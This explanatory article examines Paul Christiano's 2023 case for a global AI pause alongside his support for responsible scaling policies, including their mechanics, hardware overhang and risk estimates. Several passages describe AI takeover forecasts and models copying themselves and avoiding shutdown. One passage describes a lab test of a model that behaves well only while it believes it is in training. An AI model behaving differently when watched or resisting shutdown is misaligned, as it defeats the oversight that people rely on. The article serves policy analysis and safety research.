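# Paul Christiano's preference for a global AI pause and his support for voluntary scaling policies

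## The policies, the pause and the author

Paul Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. He founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and has since worked on AI safety for the US government and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company behind ChatGPT. In October 2023 he published a post, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought that a global, long-lasting and enforced pause on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day and their development) would reduce risk more than even very good company policies could. He also supported responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which a developer publicly states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, which protections each one requires, and when it would stop if those protections are missing.

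Much of the argument over whether these positions are compatible is about what "pause" means. A scaling policy includes a sort of pause, but a weaker one than the people demanding a halt to AI development had in mind.

### How a scaling policy works

The fullest early account of the idea is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023. METR was then ARC Evals, the team at ARC that tested models for dangerous capabilities. METR defines an RSP as a policy that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue deploying models or making them more capable. "Scaling" here includes better tools, prompting and fine-tuning as well as bigger training runs.

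METR wanted five things in a good policy. The developer should state its limits (the test observations that would mean it is unsafe to continue), the protections it relies on, and its procedure for catching warning signs early. It should also say how it would respond if a model crosses a limit and the protections cannot catch up quickly, including whether it is prepared to pause. Finally, the developer should be accountable, with some way for outsiders to check that it is doing all this and to notice if it rewrites the policy in a hurry.

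METR gives the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the biology needed to make a weapon. The developer must stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from stealing the model's weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights can get round any restrictions on its use. If the developer cannot stop users from getting the help, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it can and build no further models with that capability until its security is good enough.

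Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had put its own policy into effect on 19 September, a week before METR's post. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and placed its current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50% overall success rate on a list of tasks. This bar is lower than it sounds, because a model needs to succeed in only 10% of attempts for a task to count as passed, according to a comment under *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* by someone who had helped to draft the testing method. The commenter added that testers should spend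 about $1,000 on computing for each task.

The protection this trigger requires is mostly security. Groups without state backing must be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and states must be unable to steal them without significant expense. Anthropic also had to write down what ASL-4 would look like and how to test for it before training any further.

If a model meets the trigger during training and the security is ready, Anthropic makes sure it is active and continues. If the security is not ready, Anthropic stops training and examines whether the test was too cautious. If it decides the test was, it writes a new one, amends the policy and resumes training, but if it concludes that the model really is close to ASL-3, training stays stopped until the protections exist. If the model has already passed the ASL-3 threshold, Anthropic locks down access to the weights, and its chief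 executive and head of security consider whether to delete them.

A company that tests too rarely will overshoot. Anthropic committed to testing every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It also aimed to set the triggers low, with a sixfold margin below the level that worried it. A model that narrowly missed the trigger at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be at about two-thirds of that level. This margin depends on the tests being accurate, but Anthropic acknowledged that no one could put a true upper bound on what a model can do, and METR worried that the science of testing was too new to guarantee warnings without constant false alarms.

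The commitments also have weaknesses. Anthropic runs the tests, judges the results and can change the rules with its board's approval. It also reserved the right to loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. METR recommended a similar exception because it worried that careful companies would slow down while careless ones raced ahead, which could leave the world worse off. Under METR's proposal, a developer that had exhausted every other way of stopping its rivals might in some scenarios keep scaling, as long as it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

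The benefit to a company of such a policy, apart from safety, is less obvious. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a summary for the British government, answers that if safety work is the only way to unlock the next model, competitive pressure starts to push towards safety work. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", which would need other developers to adopt policies of similar strength. In September 2023, METR could only hope that more than one would do so within a few months.

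### What "pause" can mean

The halt in a scaling policy is a conditional pause that begins only if tests find a stated danger while the matching protections are missing, and ends when those protections are in place. The best-known pause proposal of 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), had no such condition. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, immediately and for at least six months. It called for the halt to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

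Who pauses is a separate question from what triggers the pause. A global pause halts frontier development in every country. A unilateral pause halts it in one company, one country or one group of countries while the rest continue. A single company's scaling policy can deliver only a unilateral pause, but a conditional pause need not be unilateral. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) sets out a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests stops work on it, and the other developers, once they hear of it, stop work on similar models. Nobody resumes until someone has analysed the danger and adequate precautions exist. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or law.

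Alaga and Schuett named the trigger for a pause as one of the main differences between their scheme and a general moratorium, but said they did not know where to set it. Pausing is so intrusive that it should be rare, yet a threshold that is too high lets dangerous models through. They also noted that competitors who agree to pause together may be breaking antitrust law, a problem that a company pausing alone would not face.

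"Pause" usually means a pause on training, although Alaga and Schuett would also have developers withhold the failed model from release, restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related research papers. None of these measures stops the production of AI chips. If production continues during a pause, computing power accumulates, and developers can use all of it at once when the pause ends. The worry about this "hardware overhang" is that AI progress would then jump suddenly, undoing some of the delay. Christiano's preferred global pause accordingly included a moratorium on developing and producing some kinds of computing hardware. He was much less sure about a halt to large training runs in the West alone.

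The first version of METR's post partly blurred these differences. METR edited it on 26 October 2023, a month after publication, because readers worried that it seemed to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, reliable global pause. The edited text describes RSPs as a first step that concerned labs could take themselves, and says that METR does not intend them as a substitute for regulation "now or in the future". METR added that views on pausing varied within the team.

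The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March and had collected 27,565 signatures by early May, but no general halt followed. Anthropic's policy and METR's post came in September. The British government, which was preparing an international summit on AI safety, took up the same idea under the name "responsible capability scaling". Six companies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) published their safety policies at its request on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration about the risks of frontier AI (UK Government, 2023). Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause development if they detected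 sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though this left open how much evidence to wait for.

### Christiano's career and his ties

Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and joined OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). While there, he co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the model is trained towards the answers they prefer. He left in 2021 and founded ARC. Its evaluations team tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to acquire resources and copy themselves, and concluded that the versions it tested lacked these capabilities. The team later became METR.

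In 2023 he held several advisory posts at once. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists him among the first five trustees of a body that can elect a growing share of the company's board, and eventually a majority. In September he joined the advisory board of the British government's AI taskforce, according to techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*. He also commented, as an outside expert, on the UK Government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit.

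In April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, made Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and run tests of frontier models for capabilities that matter to national security. He told TIME that he had resigned from Anthropic's Trust before taking the post. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. The Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the OpenAI company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he joined both boards. He remains an adviser at CAISI, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

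Only some of this bears on what he wrote in October 2023. Most directly, he was defending something he had helped to build. METR credits him with much of the intellectual content and design of RSPs, and Anthropic described its own commitments as being in the spirit of the framework that he and ARC Evals were developing. In a podcast interview from the same month, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel presented him as leading the push to get labs to adopt such policies. ARC Evals also stood to gain, at least in standing, if every developer needed outside testing.

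His seat on Anthropic's Trust is more awkward. In the October post he called Anthropic's policy a significant step in the right direction, and that policy required the board to consult the Trust before changing it. Trustees held no equity, so he had no shareholding to protect, but he might still have been slower to find fault with a company he helped to oversee. Some evidence suggests otherwise. He listed several weaknesses in the policy, including the lack of independent oversight of changes to it, and he told Patel he would be unhappy if Anthropic alone decided when to hand the future over to AI systems.

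Christiano's job at OpenAI had ended two years before he made his 2023 argument and probably matters little here. The government post and the OpenAI board seat came afterwards, so they cannot have shaped that argument, though they matter for his 2026 statements. He made those statements in a personal capacity, as he and Wiblin noted when they published his lectures that November. Readers discussing his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* disagreed about the effect of the board seat. One complained that he had softened his writing even further. Another found the statement stark by his earlier standards and thought that the growing immediacy of the risk might outweigh any softening.

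Holden Karnofsky, whom METR also thanked for help with its post, was another advocate of scaling policies with a link to Anthropic. He opened *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He said he wrote it because several people had told him he should say publicly whether he favoured an AI pause.

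## What Christiano argued in October 2023

Christiano began *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* by writing that most people he talked to liked scaling policies, but some were unsure how the policies would affect regulation. That question was narrower than the one people were putting to Karnofsky. Christiano devoted only three paragraphs specifically to pausing.

Christiano thought AI developers were not ready to work with very powerful AI. In his view, they lacked the scientific understanding to deploy superhuman systems without considerable risk, and the security and internal controls even to train such systems safely. If protections did not improve, he believed AI development should eventually be paused. He thought the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. He still considered it defensible for a company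 or country to continue for now if it had a good enough plan for noticing and reacting to growing risk.

### His order of preference

Christiano did not number his options, but he fairly clearly ranked a lasting, enforced global pause that also covers hardware first, because it would reduce risk the most. His reservation was mostly political, since the world was not united around minimising catastrophic risk and he did not expect governments to agree to such a pause without much clearer evidence of danger. The pause would also have major downsides, which he did not spell out. He did not want it to be "the only option on the table".

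Christiano ranked binding regulation, leading eventually to international coordination, below that. He called this the most realistic approach if the risk is large. He thought companies acting voluntarily would probably not all sign up or accept enough oversight, and that the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to offer. He thought the risk, including some risk of a catastrophe surprisingly soon, was high enough that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. But governments did not share his view of the risk. In a reply under the post, he noted that he was not "the median voter or decision-maker", so he would state his view and then try to persuade people or find a workable compromise.

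Christiano thought good scaling policies could get most of the benefit of a global pause, perhaps cutting risk tenfold, while appealing to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. METR explained in a post that if a policy's tests are accurate, people who expect dangerous capabilities should expect the policy to halt development, while people who think the worry is overblown should expect it to let development continue. Christiano worried that a lot of risk would remain and, above all, that developers might not adopt good policies or carry them out properly.

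Regulation and good policies overlap more than this order suggests. When a commenter doubted that companies could achieve so much, Christiano replied that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development". The very good policies in his estimate were therefore not purely voluntary. He preferred regulation mainly because it would bind everyone, though it could contain many of the same rules as company policies.

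He ranked rough, early policies lower but still thought they helped. For example, he believed Anthropic's policy reduced risk by making key protections urgent and by raising the chance of a pause if the company could not put them in place quickly. He ranked having no policy last, along with having only a vague promise to improve safety at some point. He welcomed criticism of the policies but did not want critics to forget that having one was significantly better than having none. The commenter who had helped to draft Anthropic's testing method worried that harsh criticism could teach companies to say as little as possible about safety. The commenter suggested that anyone criticising a company's policy should also name the prominent developers that had not published one.

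### A pause in the West alone

A halt to large training runs in the West does not have a clear place in this ranking. Christiano called its effect on catastrophic risk "more ambiguous" if production of new computing hardware continued. He argued that AI development would later catch up faster because more hardware would be available, and that some development would move to jurisdictions with laxer rules.

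He had worked through the catch-up argument a few months earlier in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, an essay about whether publishing what models can do would speed up AI dangerously. If AI labs buy every available GPU (the type of chip used to train models) today, they can train bigger models next year. After that, they have to wait for the manufacturer TSMC to make more chips, and then for new factories. Moving fast now uses up the easy gains and slows progress later, while a pause leaves those gains available and makes progress faster afterward.

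Christiano thought the world would have been safer if someone had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, on a larger number of worse computers, because any further progress would then have required huge spending or a lot of human labour, and regulation would have been easier.

He put numbers on the argument for language-model agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task step by step. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days. He also guessed that an extra day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, because researchers could by then study the dangerous behaviour directly and governments would be more willing to act. He wrote that he felt "similar ambivalence about many forms of pause".

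By the same reasoning, if catch-up growth later takes back a fraction *c* of each day gained, and a day later is worth *v* times a day now, the net gain from pausing for one day is 1 − *cv*. In his replies to the October post, Christiano agreed that a pause in the United States would slow AI materially, but he did not know whether development would bounce back by 10%, 50% or 90%. If *v* is 2, the net gain is 0.8 days at 10%, zero at 50%, and −0.8 days at 90%. A pause in 2023 could therefore delay AI and still leave the world worse off, if catch-up growth took away enough of the more valuable time later.

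In a footnote to *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano guessed that *c* is positive for software and AI investment, but well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing power. Slowing hardware by a day would then cause further delay later instead of catch-up. If everything slows by one day, *c* is zero and the world gains exactly one day. This would be a further reason for the global pause to cover hardware.

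In the comments, one reader questioned his worry about laxer jurisdictions, asking which places he meant and saying that Silicon Valley was already close to the laxest jurisdiction on Earth for technology. Christiano answered that if the West paused, anywhere that did not would be much laxer. He did not think any jurisdiction had rules that meaningfully reduced catastrophic risk, but he thought the United States, the European Union and Britain were by far the closest to having them. His reply addresses the question about laxity but does not show that the chips and researchers would move, which the reader had also called uncertain.

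Karnofsky had a similar fear about what campaigning for a pause might produce. In *We're not ready* he described a "partial pause" in which some countries stop and many researchers move to countries that don't, or in which governments ban large training runs but allow better algorithms, post-training improvements and more hardware.

### Whether overhang is likely

Evidence from other technologies weighs against the catch-up argument. In December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents for AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, and his short answer was that there were none. He examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth as the technology used inputs that had kept improving.

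The closest case Heninger found was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get those engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years before stalling again, without quite returning to the old trend. Few people put much money into land speed records, so this is weak evidence of what a rich industry would do. When readers proposed navies as a counterexample, Heninger reported in a follow-up comment on LessWrong that he had found something similar in the US navy between the wars, but not in the other great powers' navies.

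Heninger gave some reasons why overhang might be rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In the 1970s, for example, strict guidelines replaced the temporary halt to recombinant DNA experiments that began in 1974. A ban can also drive away investors and researchers, who may not come back quickly. And because AI companies buy so many advanced chips, stopping AI development would probably slow progress in chips too. Heninger still considered overhang "bad and plausible", but thought AI development would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate.

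A reader of AI Impacts pointed out that progress in most other technologies usually depends on research into the technology itself, whereas the bottleneck for AI might be computing power, which could keep getting cheaper during a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compared a model in which labs catch up completely after a pause with one in which they resume at the old rate, and concluded that the truth was somewhere in between.

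Christiano guesses that a day of delay later is worth twice as much as a day now, so a Western pause stops being helpful once development recovers only half the lost ground. Heninger's history is a good reason to expect a smaller recovery than that, but it doesn't show how much more a later day of delay is worth. It also applies imperfectly to a Western pause, because Heninger considered a worldwide ban. If only the West paused, companies elsewhere would still buy chips and hire researchers, which weakens two of Heninger's reasons for expecting a slow recovery.

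*Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the claim that overhang makes a pause harmful from the claim that it makes a pause less helpful than it seems. Christiano was confident only of the second, weaker claim, but thought the first might be true. He did not present overhang as a reason to hurry, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did in 2023. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that Altman undercut this argument by then rushing to build far more hardware. It adds that an overhang can appear without a pause, because if training a powerful model takes more computing power than running it, the end of training frees enough hardware to run many copies.

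### The rules he thought governments should already have

Although Christiano had doubts about a Western pause, he did not oppose slowing down. He wrote that if governments shared his view of the risk, they should already be introducing domestic rules that would often cause temporary pauses or slowdowns in practice.

One possibility was to require developers to add protective measures before training models larger than any that then existed. Some of these measures, such as major improvements in information security or in methods for evaluating risk, could take a long time, and larger training runs would have to wait for them. Another possibility was to limit how fast the effective training compute of frontier models could grow, which would let society adapt more gradually and make sudden surprises less likely.

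These proposals are in some tension with his objections to a unilateral pause. A country that delays its own developers until their security improves is also slowing down alone, and rivals abroad can use the time. Christiano did not discuss this directly. The best defence is probably that his rules would partly address the catch-up problem. A limit on growth would still apply after a delay, so companies could not use all their accumulated hardware at once, and a delay for better security would at least end with better security. Under either rule, work could still move abroad.

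One comment under the post suggested using hardware for that purpose. The commenter said that politically realistic controls on chips could buy significant time, or that countries could make access to chips conditional on appropriate regulation and international verification. The commenter thought this increasingly plausible because the United States was already trying to control access to hardware. In his replies, Christiano also mentioned export controls on countries that refused to join an international scheme, and he thought it reasonable to include them in a very good version of his policies.

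### From company policy to law

Christiano wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" about voluntary policies if he had thought they would make regulation harder. He believed they would make it easier, for several related reasons.

A published policy gives governments information about what companies already do, which can help them design or justify rules. It also builds the procedures and experience that regulators would need. When a large developer accepts that serious precautions might be necessary, the idea becomes harder to dismiss as extreme. Publication also gives outsiders specific commitments to criticise, so they can press for better ones.

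METR had described how this might happen. Several developers would adopt reasonably strong policies, outsiders would compare them and find faults, and the companies would solve many of the practical problems by putting their policies into practice. Governments could then draw on tested methods and hire people who had used them. METR thought outsiders would probably want higher safety standards than developers had set for themselves, so it did not expect regulators simply to copy the companies.

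Christiano's evidence for this path was modest. He said he was not an expert on policy, and relied partly on his impression that people with more expertise broadly agreed with him. He had also mostly seen voluntary policies discussed, and mostly argued for them himself, in cases where the most likely alternative seemed to be less action. His argument would give much less reason to support a voluntary policy in a country ready to pass a strong law, where the policy might be a distraction.

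Some commenters disagreed about how politics works. One supporter of the policies thought the dispute often depended on whether political influence is a limited resource. If there is a single narrow chance to pass a law, an inadequate measure could waste it. But this supporter thought small steps usually lead to larger ones, because a government can easily give an existing regulator more work and seldom abolishes one. The critics suspected that companies would use the policies to make further scaling look safe.

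Christiano thought the outcome should not depend on companies' good intentions. When another commenter suggested that cynics and optimists could only wait and see, he replied that outsiders could start work immediately by asking whether a policy would be effective, whether anyone outside the company could verify it, and which developers had no comparable policy. They could then push for improvements or government action.

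Christiano had less to offer people worried about dangers that nobody had yet thought of. One commenter argued that these "unknown unknowns" were reason enough to stop, unless someone could show that a bit more scaling would help safety. Christiano accepted the concern but said that nobody could shift the burden of proof "by fiat", because governments and companies still had to be persuaded. He thought specific policies made that conversation easier than vague assurances did. The commenter agreed that specific commitments were better than nothing, but feared that regulation built on them would cover only problems for which there was already concrete evidence.

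### Anthropic's policy and the word "responsible"

Anthropic's first policy was the main concrete example Christiano had to assess. He liked that named test results would move a model to ASL-3, and he put the chance that this trigger would come before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. In a comment, he explained that it was useful to test whether a model could copy itself and survive without help, because this was probably easier than almost anything catastrophic, such as organising a coup or developing superhuman weapons. But he thought that by the time a model could do it, there would already be a meaningful chance of catastrophe unless developers had much more thorough tests in place. He was also slightly nervous that the idea sounded like science fiction to most people.

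He praised the security goal for ASL-3, the requirement to define ASL-4 before going further, and Anthropic's early thoughts on what ASL-4 might involve. Anthropic's examples included a model that had become the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, and one that could copy itself and avoid shutdown in the real world until people made a focused effort to stop it. Christiano expected that protecting such a model from determined states would be extremely difficult and that showing it was safe would require new science. His praise for the early thoughts on ASL-4 seems generous, because Anthropic warned that its guesses about higher levels would probably differ greatly from the final version.

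His criticisms were practical. He called the tests "extremely rough and preliminary" and wanted a clearer link between their results and actual risk. As far as he knew, nobody had worked out the audits and simulated attacks that would let outsiders trust Anthropic's security. He considered the board's approval of changes "much better than nothing", but not enough. He thought that if Anthropic could not yet say more about ASL-4, it could at least describe how it would decide whether protections were adequate.

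Christiano publicly supported Anthropic's policy as a compromise, though he thought it too lenient. He saw a small but real risk even before a model reached ASL-3, and in the comments he said he would vote for a lower threshold or for stronger protections on any system bigger than Meta's LLaMA model, released in February 2023. GPT-4 was almost certainly bigger than that already.

He also had doubts about the name. He wrote that people could reasonably complain that private companies causing even a 1% risk of extinction were not being "responsible". He saw one advantage in the word, which was that a company claiming to act responsibly invites criticism when it cannot defend the claim. But he thought it could also give people a false sense of security, both about catastrophe and about AI's other effects on society. He cared more about the contents of the policies and was willing to drop the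 name. One commenter accepted "responsible" but objected that "scaling" implied companies could safely make ever more capable models and would continue to do so. The commenter suggested "responsible training and deployment policy" instead.

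## What level of risk he called acceptable

Christiano did not settle on one acceptable level of risk in his October 2023 post or in his interview with Patel that month. In the post, he called it defensible to continue AI development for now and accepted that people could object to a 1% risk of extinction. He also wanted the public to demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He told Patel that in an ideal world developers would want to keep risk to "1% or a couple of percent", or perhaps lower.

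### What each remark covers

The remark about continuing applied only to late 2023, and only to developers with a good enough plan for handling growing risk. Christiano put no number on the risk, but he explained his reasoning to Patel. He thought GPT-4 could do real harm, but he saw little danger of catastrophic misuse or of it contributing to an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and humans can no longer stop or correct them. He therefore thought labs did not need to be very careful with GPT-4 to avoid a catastrophe. Their most important job was to check that the danger was in fact low, notice when that changed, and have a reasonable plan for what to do then.

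"Defensible" is weaker than "acceptable". Christiano favoured stricter rules than Anthropic's for systems as big as GPT-4, so he was willing to defend other people's decision to take a risk that he would have preferred to reduce.

The 1% in the October post comes just after Christiano's estimate that very good policies might cut risk tenfold. He was conceding that a lot of risk would remain, so the figure looks more like a guess at the remaining risk than a limit on acceptable risk. Nothing in the passage suggests that he would have been content with a risk slightly below 1%. He added that a more pessimistic person might still expect a 10% or greater risk of global catastrophe even if every developer had a very good policy. A participant in the online dialogue *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* also seems to have read the 1% as a guess at the remaining risk. This participant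 doubted that the policies would reduce the risk to 1%, because they started from a somewhat higher estimate than Christiano's.

Christiano gave the figure in the interview when Patel asked whether scaling policies would just slow down the most careful companies. He imagined a developer explaining what it would do if everyone were behaving responsibly. It would want to keep risk to "1% or a couple of percent or whatever", or even lower, "depending on how you feel". He was speaking loosely, and partly for someone else. He didn't specify the outcome or the period, but a moment later he mentioned everyone being killed, so he probably meant the total risk of extinction, or something close to it, from developing the technology, rather than the risk in a single year.

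Christiano described a 1% risk once as a level that people could reasonably object to, and once as roughly what responsible developers might aim for. These remarks are compatible, since the public can have good reason to reject a target that developers chose in good faith, and Christiano seems to have thought the public should reject this one. Companies would get much of the benefit of going ahead while everyone else shared the danger. That is a good reason not to let companies choose the limit, though Christiano did not spell out this argument.

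### One company, one model, or the whole transition

In the comments, Beth Barnes of ARC Evals, who had helped to draft Anthropic's testing method, agreed that an individual company or country could defend continuing, but didn't think it sensible for the world as a whole. Barnes saw perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that better software around the model and further fine-tuning would overcome the key limitations of the language-model agents of the day. Barnes said this chance was high enough that, if running the world, Barnes would not scale up existing systems or release them openly.

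That figure is the chance of an unexpected jump in capability. The chance of a catastrophe would be smaller, since a more capable agent might do no great harm. Barnes wanted a much stricter standard for the world than "1% or a couple of percent", but accepted that a single company might reasonably continue. Christiano likewise used "defensible" to describe what a company or country could do, while his preference for a pause concerned what the world should do.

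A risk limit applied to each generation of models can allow much more total risk than the same limit applied to the whole transition to very powerful AI. If 20 successive generations each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A 1% limit for the whole transition would allow only about 0.05% per generation. Christiano's remark to Patel makes most sense as a target for the whole transition, while his comment about GPT-4 covered only the systems that existed then.

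Two of Christiano's figures describe how often a warning might fail, not how much risk he would accept. He had well over 90% confidence in Anthropic's ASL-3 trigger, and he said in a comment that safety standards need to give the answer "unsafe" in more than 90% of the cases where a system really is unsafe. If a fifth of all possible futures contained a catastrophe and the warning came too late in 5% of those, late warnings would account for one percentage point of risk. The other 19 points would depend on what people did after a timely warning, which worried Christiano more.

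When Patel asked what would satisfy him that a human-level model was not itself a danger to humanity, Christiano described the evidence he would want but gave no maximum acceptable probability of harm. The developer would first need to secure the weights and have internal controls that held up against both malicious employees and malicious models. He thought this would mostly deal with the risk from a model that was sitting unused, and that most of the remaining risk would come from using it. Before wide deployment, he wanted the developer to "bound the probability" that some event would cause all its AI systems to do something very harmful together.

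He suggested two kinds of evidence. One comes from testing the model in many situations where it might cause harm, such as someone trying to recruit it for a robot rebellion, and showing that it can't tell these tests from real use. In the strict version, researchers train the model to tell the two apart and see whether it still fails. Christiano thought this might be achievable in 2023 but would almost certainly stop working at some level of capability.

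The other kind comes from trying to produce dangerous misalignment in the laboratory. For example, researchers might train a model to get as many paperclips as possible over five days, teach it a lot about how its training works, and then train it to get apples. A model that still wanted paperclips might pursue apples while it thought it was in training, then go back to paperclips afterwards. If researchers could not create this behaviour even under ideal conditions, that would be some reassurance. Christiano thought they were more likely to succeed. They would then need to show that they could detect and fix the problem, with a reasonable margin of safety for the real system.

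None of this evidence gives a figure like "0.8%". Someone would still have to judge whether a model is safe enough, though the evidence would probably support a judgement that it is.

### His forecast of April 2023

Christiano had published probabilities six months earlier, in a short post about how likely a really bad outcome from AI was. They describe what he expected to happen. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

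| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Takeover by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| Takeover later, by smarter AI that those systems build | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

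The last figure is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. He thought almost all of the takeover risk fell within ten years of powerful AI.

In this forecast, most humans die in only about half of AI takeovers, mainly because Christiano thought AI systems might care a small amount about people. He also allowed that a takeover might not be an objectively terrible future, though he expected it to be pretty bad on average. On these estimates, a 1% limit on the risk of takeover would be about twice as strict as a 1% limit on the risk of a takeover that kills most people. His October remarks did not make clear which he meant.

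He warned readers that the numbers had only "0.5 significant figures" and said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% estimate for takeover by systems that humans build had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

Christiano's estimates already assume that people try to prevent disaster. In a reply, he put the chance of takeover by human-built systems at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with his overall estimate of 15%. He also had little sympathy for anyone who was confident either that the problem was real and hard to fix or that it wasn't.

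He wrote the post largely because he had seen people misinterpret a few numbers he quoted on a podcast, probably *Bankless*. Fortune (2023) reported that he had told *Bankless* there was maybe a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, and that the overall chance of "doom" shortly after human-level AI might be closer to 50-50. These figures are fairly close to the 11% and 46% in his list, but they don't indicate how much risk he was willing to accept.

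His 22% forecast for takeover is roughly 10 to 20 times the target of "1% or a couple of percent" he mentioned to Patel. Even his 11% forecast for takeovers that kill most people is several times higher than that target. This gap helps explain how he could call the risk from existing models low and still think a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He expected the models to change and doubted that the world would handle the change safely enough.

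### Counterfactual risk

After his remark about an ideal world, Christiano told Patel that in the real world, enough other people might be acting unsafely that a developer would think larger compromises worthwhile. The developer might reason that if it doesn't kill everyone, someone else will, so the risk it adds by taking part (its counterfactual risk) is much lower than the risk its own systems pose.

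Suppose other developers already impose a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a careful company would impose 1% if it were alone. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.90 × 0.99, or 89.1%, so the total risk is 10.9%, and the careful company adds 0.9 percentage points.

That is still an increase. To make the world safer overall, the company must reduce the risk from everyone else by more than it adds. In this example, it would have to bring their risk below about 9.1%. It might do this by sharing safety research, by showing that strict precautions are practical, or by persuading governments to impose them on everyone. If it has no such influence, the world would be better off without it, even though its own models are ten times safer than the rest.

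In general, a company with risk *f* adds *f*(1 − *r*) when the others impose a risk *r*. The more dangerous everyone else is, the less any one company appears to add. If *r* is 50%, a careful company with a 1% risk adds only half a percentage point. If catastrophe is certain anyway, even a reckless company adds nothing, so the argument that "someone else will kill everyone anyway" would excuse almost anything.

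A group of companies could also use the argument to excuse one another. If ten developers each imposed a 10% risk, together they would create a risk of about 65%. But if any one of them left, the total would fall by only about 4 percentage points, so each could sincerely say that its own contribution is small, and its arithmetic would be right.

The company also has to guess how its rivals will respond. Suppose its presence intensifies competition and raises the others' risk from 10% to 12%. The total is then almost 12.9%, nearly three points higher than if the company had stayed out. A company that wants to continue has an obvious reason to assume that it makes its rivals more careful. It also has to estimate its own risk, which is hard even without a motive to underestimate it.

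The essay *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* similarly attacks METR's exception for developers with reckless rivals, calling it the "white knight clause". It objects that no company considers itself the bad guy. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind could say they need to be at the frontier to solve alignment, while Meta and the French developer Mistral could say that spreading AI widely prevents a concentration of power. The essay argues that companies shouldn't decide whether to increase catastrophic risk for all of society, and that the clause effectively destroys the commitment.

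METR had tried to discourage developers from using the exception. A developer that used it would have to admit that its work was no longer safe and keep working with governments on limits that would also bind itself. Few companies would want to make that admission to a regulator. But the objection is still strong, because METR's outline lets the developer decide whether the risk from other developers is unacceptable and whether it has tried everything else.

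Christiano said that even a developer making these compromises should publish the policy it would like to follow, the policy it actually follows, and its reasons for thinking laxer practices are dangerous. Publishing these makes the counterfactual argument easier to check, although it doesn't show that the company's estimate of its effect on rivals is right.

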